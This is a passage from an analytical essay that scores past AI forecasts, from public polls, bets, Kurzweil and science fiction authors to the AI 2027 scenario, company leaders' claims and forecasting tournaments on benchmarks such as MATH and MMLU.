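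Predictions are easier to check when the survey question includes a time frame. In a later Eurobarometer survey, over a third of respondents expected robots to be able to do their job at least partly "in the future", according to Juretzki's *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*. They can't be proven wrong, because the question set no deadline. A Swedish survey described in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) instead asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans. Anyone who said yes then chose a period: less than a year, one to five years, six to ten, and so on up to "more than 20 years". Somebody who chose one to five years will be wrong if machines still can't do this in 2030. The survey separated people who expected this soon from those who expected it eventually, but it didn't ask how confident they were.

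| Poll | Prediction | Share who expected it | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2010 | Computers converse like a human being | 81% | 2050 | True by 2025 |
| Eurobarometer, 2012 | Robots commonly do housework within five years | 8% | 2017 | Failed, unless vacuum cleaners count |
| Pew, 2014 | Computers match people at important art | 51% | 2064 | Disputed |
| Pew, 2015 | Machines do much of today's human work | 65% | 2065 | Open |
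| Pew, 2015 | Own job exists in its current form | 80% of workers | 2065 | Open |
| Gallup, 2017 | Own job lost to technology within five years | 13% of workers | 2022 | No mass unemployment; individual answers unscored |
| Gallup, 2017 | Own job lost to technology within 20 years | 26% of workers | 2037 | Open |
| Associated Press, 2017 | Own job safe for at least a decade | Most | 2027 | Open |

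### Hacker News, graded ten years later

Forum comments are more useful than polls in one way, because people explain their views. The comments also stay online with a date attached, but somebody has to read them. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, gave this job to a language model, using comments from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers and start-up founders. Its users know far more about computers than the average poll respondent, though few are AI researchers.

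Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, describes the method:

1. A program collected the 30 articles on the site's front page for each of the 31 days of December 2015, along with all the comments.
2. It sent each article and its comments to OpenAI's GPT 5.1 Thinking, with instructions to use hindsight.
3. The model summarised the discussion, described what had happened since, and chose the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments.
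4. It then gave individual commenters grades on a scale from A+ to F, and gave the thread a score from 0 to 10 for how interesting it was in retrospect.
5. The program averaged each person's grades and ranked the commenters in a "Hall of Fame".

Another language model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, wrote most of the program in about three hours. Grading all 930 threads took about an hour and cost $58. Karpathy (2025) adds in *HN Time Capsule* that the grading model could use a web browser to look up what had happened.

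Two of the most popular threads were about AI. One, on 11 December, covered the launch of OpenAI. It attracted 376 comments and got an interest score of 10 on Karpathy's page for that day. The other, five days later, was about George Hotz, the first person to hack the iPhone, who was building a self-driving car at home. It attracted 447 comments and scored 9. The model based these scores on how interesting the threads were, not on whether the commenters were right.

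An accurate commenter in 2015 would have predicted that OpenAI would need investors and that Hotz would end up making a driving aid, both of which contradicted the founders' plans. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted OpenAI's announcement, which described a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed far more money than donors would give. Hotz planned to sell a $999 driving kit by the end of 2016, but cancelled it that October after a letter from the US road safety regulator. His company later sold a device that steers and brakes while the driver stays alert.

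Even on those two days, AI was a minor subject, with three of the 30 threads on 11 December and two of the 30 on 16 December. The highest-ranked commenter in *Hall of Fame* (Karpathy, 2025) earned almost all of his 25 grades for remarks on programming languages and web browsers, and the runner-up wrote mostly about computer security.

A few of the graded comments concern AI. One person got an A for predicting that researchers would use machine learning to search for better designs of machine-learning systems. That grade seems fair, since Google researchers published a well-known method for doing so in November 2016. Another got an A for identifying California's restrictions as a barrier to Google's robotaxis. That grade is more doubtful, because the commenter was describing rules that California had just proposed, and the cars also had years of technical problems ahead. Still, the rules probably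 mattered, since Waymo started its public driverless service in Arizona rather than California.

Many of the grades are not for predictions. The model gave an A for an accurate account of how American bombers flew over Japan in the Second World War, and a C to somebody who had submitted an article and made "no visible prediction". The instructions encouraged this by requiring a most prescient and a most wrong comment for every thread, without telling the model to leave out people who hadn't forecast anything.

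In a Hacker News discussion of the project, Karpathy admitted that the model was too willing to grade comments that were good or bad in a general sense. He also noticed that it recognised well-known usernames and seemed slightly biased by them. One person in the Hall of Fame said that he had tried not to make predictions over the years and thought he had succeeded.

Other users compared the grades with the full comments and found several that were unfair:

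- A commenter got a C- for saying that the programming language Swift "could become a serious Javascript competitor". The sentence before it shows that he was hoping for this.
- Another got an F for dismissing the case for encrypting every website. He had added an update thanking the people who answered him and accepting some of their points.
- A third got a D for saying that Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, had been "kind of right" to predict that the iPhone would not win a significant market share. The commenter had cited figures showing Android phones at 79% and iPhones at 14%. The model judged this by the iPhone's profits and its strength in rich countries, which is only one reasonable meaning of "significant".

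The model also found real forecasts. One user wrote that the Pebble smartwatch was the most successful Kickstarter product so far, but that the virtual-reality company Oculus would do better in the long run. Pebble shut down about a year later, and Oculus became the basis of Meta's virtual-reality business.

These examples come from people looking for mistakes, so they don't show how often the model was wrong. Nobody has published a systematic check. To do one, researchers could hide the usernames, have several people mark which comments in a random sample are forecasts and whether they came true, and compare their verdicts with the model's. Until then, the Hall of Fame is a good way to find old comments worth reading, but it isn't evidence of who can forecast.

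Users in the same discussion argued about which predictions deserve credit. One thought the "boring" comments had aged best, and another replied that anybody can predict that the sun will rise. A third suggested giving more credit for predictions that seemed unlikely at the time. The idea is sensible, but the commenters of 2015 rarely gave probabilities, so a grader would have to guess which predictions had seemed unlikely.

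A year ago, some users went on to predict how language models would develop. One thought that models had used up most of what humans had written and would increasingly learn from their own poor output, which would "increasingly shatter the illusion of intelligence". Another called continued improvement well past human ability the boring prediction, and several people replied that progress always levels off. None of them gave a date. So far, the user who expected continued improvement looks much closer to the truth, since AI systems have proved several famous mathematical conjectures in the year since.

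### Three bets

People who bet have to write down what they mean, because each side wants to stop the other from winning on a technicality. Settled bets can show which side of a particular argument had the better forecast, and how much work it takes to turn that argument into a question with an answer. They can't show how accurate the public is, because a bet requires two people who disagree, and one of them will always be right.

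**Alexander and Vitor on image generators.** In June 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw impressive pictures but mixed up the details of complicated requests. Alexander thought larger models would soon fix this. Vitor, one of his readers, thought truly solving it might require general human-level intelligence. They bet $100 on five prompts, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The best model available on 1 June 2025 would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each had an image that was correct in every detail.

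Alexander announced that he had won after only three months, using Google's Imagen. The model did not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, as the terms allowed. Vitor and many other readers disputed that the details were right, and Alexander withdrew the claim. He announced a win again in July 2025, using the image generator that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT that March. If that was the first model to meet the terms, it came only two months before the deadline.

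The stake was small, but the bet turned a vague disagreement about whether a machine understands a sentence into a count of correct pictures. The two men could still disagree about whether a detail in a picture was correct. The bet also left the original question open, because Vitor may have been wrong about how hard the prompts were, or the prompts may have been a poor test of the understanding he had in mind.

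**Caplan and Barnett on exam grades.** In January 2023, Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett, who researches the future of AI, each bet $500 on whether an AI would get A's on at least five out of six of Caplan's economics exams before 2029. Caplan bet that none would. GPT-4 got an A on one exam that March, which was not enough to settle the bet. Caplan then gave it a new exam in case it had seen the old one, and it got another A.

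Requiring five A's was a sensible precaution against a lucky result or a leaked exam. It also meant that Caplan could admit he had been wrong before he had formally lost. He had won many earlier bets, largely by betting that nothing dramatic would happen. That approach failed here because he treated one model's D as a guide to the next six years.

**Kapor and Kurzweil on the Turing test.** In 2002 Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the futurist Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each man put up $10,000. The bet is still open, and the winnings will go to a charity the winner chooses.

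Their version of the test is far harder than Turing's. Three judges each interview the computer and three humans by text, for two hours per candidate and 24 hours in total. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must match or beat that of two of the three humans. Kurzweil would have won by Turing's five-minute standard in 2025, but a model that passes that test might not be able to pass as human for two hours with a judge who had prepared for the interview.

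The detailed rules protect Kapor from losing to a chatbot with a good cover story, like the one that posed as a Ukrainian teenager in 2014. They also create a risk for Kurzweil, because a machine that knows far more than any person and answers much faster has to hide both advantages to pass. Companies have little commercial reason to build a system that can do this for two hours, so Kapor could win even if machines surpass people at most of what the test was meant to measure.

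## How do well-known futurists and AI company leaders score?

Ray Kurzweil, the optimist in that last bet, has published hundreds of other predictions with target dates, enough to calculate a hit rate. But graders have put that rate anywhere from 3% to 94%, depending on which predictions they chose and how they scored them.

### Kurzweil's many scores

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, split the description of 2009 into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to mark each one on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) reports marks from nine volunteers and from a second group on Youtopia, a website for voluntary work. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019. This time 34 volunteers gave 3,078 marks, and 24 of them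 marked every prediction.

| Grader | Predictions | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, one count | 108 | 94% | – | – |
| Kurzweil, another count | 147 | 86% | – | – |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% | 10% | about 66% |
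| Dan Luu | 59, for dates up to 2019 | 7% | left out | 93% |

Kurzweil's 86% counts 12 predictions that were a year or two off as correct. Without them, his score is 78%, still nearly twice what the more lenient volunteers gave his predictions for 2009.

Much of the remaining gap comes from how graders divide up sentences. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got one right out of two. A grader who treated the sentence as a single prediction would have marked it false.

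Luu grades in this stricter way. Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019, and Luu marked this wrong because the "and" requires both parts to be true. By 2019 neural networks were recognising speech and translating text for hundreds of millions of people, but genetic algorithms, which improve a design by random variation and selection, were still a niche method. It seems fairer to grade the two parts separately, since few people in 1999 expected neural networks to do so well.

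Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were mostly wrong, though the exact score depends on how one counts the volunteers' marks. Of all the marks, 12% were "true". Luu averaged the marks for each prediction, and only three of the 105 averages (3%) rounded to "true". Volunteers could skip predictions, which Luu thinks makes the 12% meaningless. That is too harsh, because only four did, and Armstrong got almost identical results without them. Averaging is also flawed, because a few dissenters can move a prediction out of the top category as easily as out of the bottom one. Even so, 32 predictions averaged "false".

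He scored best when he predicted that existing problems would continue. The volunteers agreed most strongly that there was still a human underclass, and second most strongly that people still worried about privacy despite strong encryption. They were unanimous on only five predictions, and they marked all five false. Most of these were about virtual reality, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye.

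Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that he gets the events right and the dates wrong. If so, his predictions for 2019 should score much better in 2029, or in 2039 if he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. But many of the predictions can only go from false to true, as with any list of future inventions, so a higher score then would be weak evidence for this defense.

Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He reasoned that the predictions were so specific that getting even 30% right was far better than chance. Luu objects that the correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as that the world economy would not collapse. Settling this would require knowing how many of the predictions an ordinary well-informed person would have believed in 1999. One reader of Armstrong's results recalled marking in the book's margins, while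 at high school, which predictions they believed, but wasn't sure where that copy was.

### Three novelists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to grade people whose fame did not come from correct predictions. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the research firm Arb to grade the predictions in their non-fiction. This is much better than starting from a list of celebrated forecasts, but it doesn't remove selection effects entirely, because novelists whose imagined futures soon looked silly may be less likely to stay famous.

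Arb spent about eight weeks on the work and searched 475 files, covering roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction. Its graders marked each prediction correct, incorrect, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives these results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

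| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous ones | Hit rate if those count as wrong | Hit rate on hard predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three were not great "but weren't terrible either". The figures are weak evidence about timing, because most of the predictions had no clear date and Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

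In his 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke predicted that AI would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities" by then, which Arb marked as a near miss. He also wrote that engineers were working on computers that program computers, and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain when these came on the market. Arb marked this wrong for 2019. AI systems began writing large amounts of working software a few years later, so the timing ratio for the arrival of such machines is about 1.2, which is very good for a forecast 33 years ahead.

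Arb scored some predictions generously. Clarke expected that by 2019 more and more descendants of factory robots would work as crime fighters, and Arb counted this as correct. Its evidence was some robot police dogs and a bomb-disposal robot that Dallas police had used to kill a suspect. These are closer to remote-controlled tools than to the robot crime fighters Clarke described.

Journalists have disagreed in much the same way about Asimov. In *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014* (1964), he wrote that robots would "neither be common nor very good in 2014" but would exist. Smithsonian Magazine listed this among his nearly exact hits. Asimov went on to imagine a robot housemaid, "large, clumsy, slow-moving", that could tidy up, clean and operate household appliances. Gizmodo thought this passage showed the wild optimism of the early 1960s.

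Gizmodo seems to have been too hard on Asimov. He predicted a robot housemaid in an IBM exhibit, where visitors would scatter rubbish to watch the robot pick it up, not in people's homes. Laboratories had robots rather like that by 2014, including one that had taken about 25 minutes to fold each towel. But the prediction that Smithsonian Magazine admired was not difficult to make, because a robot was already working in an American car factory when he wrote it.

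Elsewhere in the essay, Asimov said that much effort would go into designing vehicles with "robot-brains", and in 2014 Google and several carmakers were doing so. He also predicted that machines would do nearly all routine jobs better than any human, and that boredom would make psychiatry the most important branch of medicine. Machines still can't do many routine physical jobs, so his prediction about routine jobs was too early by a ratio of at least 1.2.

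### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky concluded from Arb's figures that Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's poor. He placed Kurzweil's between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu published a much harsher review of futurists the same year. He took his main sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. None of those with enough clear predictions to score was right more than 10% of the time, and the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time.

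Luu would mark some items differently from Arb. Arb gave the mark "unambiguously right" to a prediction that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", so it counts as a hit in the totals that Karnofsky used. Luu would leave it out, because a statement that something may well happen is still true if it doesn't. He also objects to a passage that Arb marked right although it consists of questions about whether computers will make sport too predictable to be exciting.

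Luu is right about both items. Removing them would lower the hit rates, and counting near misses as misses would lower the rates further. But Luu accepts that even then the novelists would do significantly better than the futurists he graded, so he and Karnofsky disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree more about what a hit rate is for. Karnofsky believes advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had told him that nobody can predict so far ahead. To answer them, he only needs to show that thoughtful people sometimes get surprising predictions right. Luu wants to know whether to believe a futurist who says something will happen, and for that purpose a 45% hit rate is bad if the futurist sounds certain.

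*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, shows the difference. Graders judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser interpreted Kahn and Wiener as 90% to 95% confident. At 90% confidence, the forecasts' average Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Karnofsky replies that overconfidence is a separate fault, and that a reader could have made good use of the forecasts by discounting them. That is reasonable, but the reader would have needed to know how much to discount them.

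Luu also accuses Karnofsky of rounding results up to suit his argument. Karnofsky had a stake in the answer, since his organisation paid for work on the risks of AI. But he linked to the full data, so anyone who distrusts the totals can mark the predictions again, and Arb offered $5 for each cell that a critic got it to change.

### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

Most futurists make separate predictions, each of which can be right even if they don't fit together. A scenario is riskier because it has to describe a sequence of events. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of how he expected AI to develop.

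Much of Kokotajlo's forecast was right. He expected companies to adapt large language models into chatbots in 2022, and users to find them fun but erratic. For 2023 he predicted enormous hype and models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that year that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Kokotajlo expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026, which was about right, though programmers had them slightly earlier.

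He was too cautious about Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced a program that had finished in the top 10% of players in an online league. If that counts as expert play, the timing ratio is between 0.3 and 0.4. He was less successful with politics. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to help split the internet into separate ideological territories, but no such clear-cut split has happened.

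No published count of hits and misses settles how good Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was. Many other people wrote about the future of AI that year, and his scenario is famous because it aged well. His next scenario, AI 2027, is a better test because it was well known from the day it appeared in April 2025. He wrote it with Eli Lifland and others after working at OpenAI. In it, AI takes over programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

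For each number in the scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the story. Where the scenario says when something will reach a certain level, this amounts to:

pace multiplier = predicted wait ÷ actual wait

The multiplier is 1 divided by the timing ratio. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are happening half as fast as predicted.

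One row covers the value of the leading AI companies. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published in April 2025. The scenario predicted valuations of $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months to reach that value, in October. The multiplier is therefore 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. This figure is rough, because counting to the end of June would give almost 0.5.

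The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests AI on fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% at the start to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

In February 2026 the authors estimated overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a timing ratio of about 1.5. They got this figure by first grouping the predictions by subject. A plain average of the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%, but they consider both worse measures. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%. Todd's estimate in October was 70% to 90%.

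The result also depended on which version of the forecast was used. The length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace in the authors' forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published graph, because that is the forecast readers saw.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptions on schedule, but some of these verdicts are lenient. For example, they had written that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams, and they counted this as right in spirit even though they doubted that many people used agents that way. Under Luu's rules, it would count as a miss. But Lifland and Kokotajlo also published a spreadsheet of every number they had graded, which few forecasters do.

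Their revenue forecasts were too low. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, compared with the scenario's forecast of $18 billion. Todd notes that the gap then widened, with the scenario forecasting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026 and Anthropic earning about $65 billion.

The multiplier can also shift the scenario's later dates. The scenario placed the rise to superintelligence 21 to 33 months after publication, and dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. In February the authors expected it somewhat later than that, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow, but by November they had moved their forecasts much earlier. Todd points out that the scenario described what they thought was the single most likely course of events, and that their middle estimates were later, so progress at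 75% of the scenario's pace doesn't mean they were wrong by that much.

### Hinton, Altman and Amodei

Scientists and company leaders mostly make predictions in speeches and interviews, where they don't have to define their terms. AI Forecast Ledger marks the following three predictions as missed.

| Who and when | Wording | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
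| Geoffrey Hinton, November 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Has not replaced radiologists; claim about skill disputed | at least 2.0 for replacement |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | end of 2025 | True for programming; disputed elsewhere | at most 1 for programming |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | "three to six months, where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | True at Anthropic by October 2025, he said; not shown for all software | at most 1.2 to 2.4 at Anthropic |

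**Hinton.** Hinton also said it might take ten years, which people usually leave out. The ten-year deadline passed in November 2026, and hospitals are still short of radiologists. One research institute projects that the number of radiologists in the US will grow by about a quarter between 2023 and 2055. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the reading of scans, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

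Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for a diagnosis. Clarke made a better prediction in 1986, when he thought doctors were more likely to use computers for a second opinion than to be replaced by them.

**Altman.** In the same sentence, Altman said the agents may "materially change the output of companies". The word "may" makes the prediction almost impossible to refute, but the Ledger's verdict is still a little harsh. By September 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was generating revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Agents for general office work did much worse that year. If Altman meant a change big enough to show in national statistics, he was too early by a ratio of at least 1.8, since Todd still saw no large effect on GDP or employment in October 2026.

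**Amodei** didn't say whose code he meant. Worldwide, AI was writing nowhere near 90% of code by September 2025. Even at Google, the share was only "well over 30%" that April, according to its chief executive. In October 2025, Amodei said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. By that test, he was at most a few months late. But Anthropic did the counting, and the share of lines AI writes is a poor measure of how much of a programmer's work it has taken over. Amodei himself had said that people would still need to specify what the program should do.

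### Can people who sell AI predict it?

Altman and Amodei have an incentive to name early dates because they need investors and customers to believe that AI will soon do more. That is a reason to ignore their forecasts, but they also see unreleased models and know how their own engineers use them, which is a reason to take the forecasts seriously.

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that company leaders, unlike most forecasters, were slightly too optimistic. This supports taking leaders' forecasts seriously, with a discount. His rule of thumb is that when a leader said six months, it took six to 18, a timing ratio of 1 to 3. Amodei's prediction fits this range if one accepts his own account of Anthropic.

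That rule comes from a period of unusually fast progress, which makes optimists look good. It also covers short forecasts, where a ratio of 3 adds only a year to a six-month prediction. The same ratio would add twenty years to a ten-year prediction. The rule doesn't work for every product, either. Elon Musk knew Tesla's software from the inside, and his promise of a million robotaxis has already taken more than four times as long as he predicted.

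Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the errors either. Hinton worked part-time for Google but had no radiology business to promote, and his prediction was off by at least as much as Amodei's. He understood neural networks better than almost anyone but knew much less about hospitals. Amodei was most accurate about programmers at his own company, whom he could observe every day. Inside knowledge therefore seems most useful for predicting what a leader's own staff and models will soon do, and much less useful for predicting how quickly other workplaces will change.

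## How well did experts, practised forecasters and the public foresee language models?

Most forecasters, unlike Altman and Amodei, cannot see unreleased models. Since 2021, several research groups have asked AI researchers, superforecasters and the public for numerical forecasts about language models. Many of the questions are about benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), because anyone can compare a forecast with the published score. Most people in all three groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the public usually expected the slowest progress.

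### A contest on Hypermind

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part on Hypermind, a website that pays forecasters for accuracy. The prizes came to only about $20 per person for each question.

MATH consists of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions, from school to professional level. The other two benchmarks test vision. In one, a system has to recognise what happens in short videos, and in the other, what is shown in pictures that somebody has subtly altered to fool it.

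| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. Google's Minerva model passed 50% on 30 June 2022, giving a timing ratio of about 0.2. The forecast for that date was 12.7%, which would have looked too high if Google had published a day later, so judging a forecast by a single day can be misleading. The forecasts for the following years would have been far too low either way.

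The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges, which should miss only one result in ten. This was partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who had no such limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026.

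Forecasts made in the summer of 2022 did better. By 30 June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that the combined forecast of Metaculus users had done best, narrowly ahead of his own. Hypermind came last, with a median forecast of 72.5% for MMLU, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing techniques should already give about 74%.

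Metaculus users did less well in an earlier tournament that offered prize money. A study for Open Philanthropy found that they too had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

Steinhardt ranked AI experts third and superforecasters fourth, using forecasts from a 2022 tournament. This part of his ranking is less certain, partly because he had to compare the tournament's forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus users expected by August 2023. He also noticed that in the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters had been 95% sure that the MATH score would be no higher than 55% in 2024. They had not foreseen Minerva, which came out around the time their answers were due. The experts may have done better simply because they heard about it sooner.

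### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran that tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which the organisers rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

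The tournament had 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI results. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The Brier scores below treat each result as a yes-or-no event that happened.

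| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
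| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

For the olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts thought the gold medal nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their score is only slightly better because both groups' forecasts were so far from 100%.

Four results are not much evidence, especially since they are not independent. Better language models raised all four scores at once, so anyone who underestimated the models in general was bound to be wrong on all four. The superforecasters still made a serious mistake about AI, but these results don't show that they forecast badly in general.

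On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about technology in both fields, so their greater accuracy on AI may owe as much to optimism as to knowledge.

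Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. A separate sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would place a typical member of the public around 97th out of 100 tournament participants.

Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

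The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have been useless for MATH, where the best score went from 7% to 50% in a day.

The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose opinions about long-term risks to humanity deserve more trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe nor people who dismiss the danger can claim that the best forecasters agree with them.

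That could change when the next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI helped to analyse the results. About three-quarters of them had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The respondents expected much faster progress than most AI researchers did. They were also more worried about it, since three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

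| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

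The median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low for OSWorld and 20 points too low for Cybench. On RE-Bench, the code a system starts with scores 0 and the standard set by human experts is 1.

Some respondents had the advantage of answering later. OpenAI announced its o3 model shortly after the survey opened, reporting scores of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath, and AI Digest added these scores to the survey several weeks after releasing it. Forecasting 40% on FrontierMath was much less bold for someone who had seen the 24% score than for someone who knew only the earlier score of 2%.

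The written explanations suggest some reasons for the errors on Cybench. Many respondents did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill, because these would attract unwelcome attention. On RE-Bench, a few people mistakenly predicted scores above 1.82, roughly the highest average its tasks allow.

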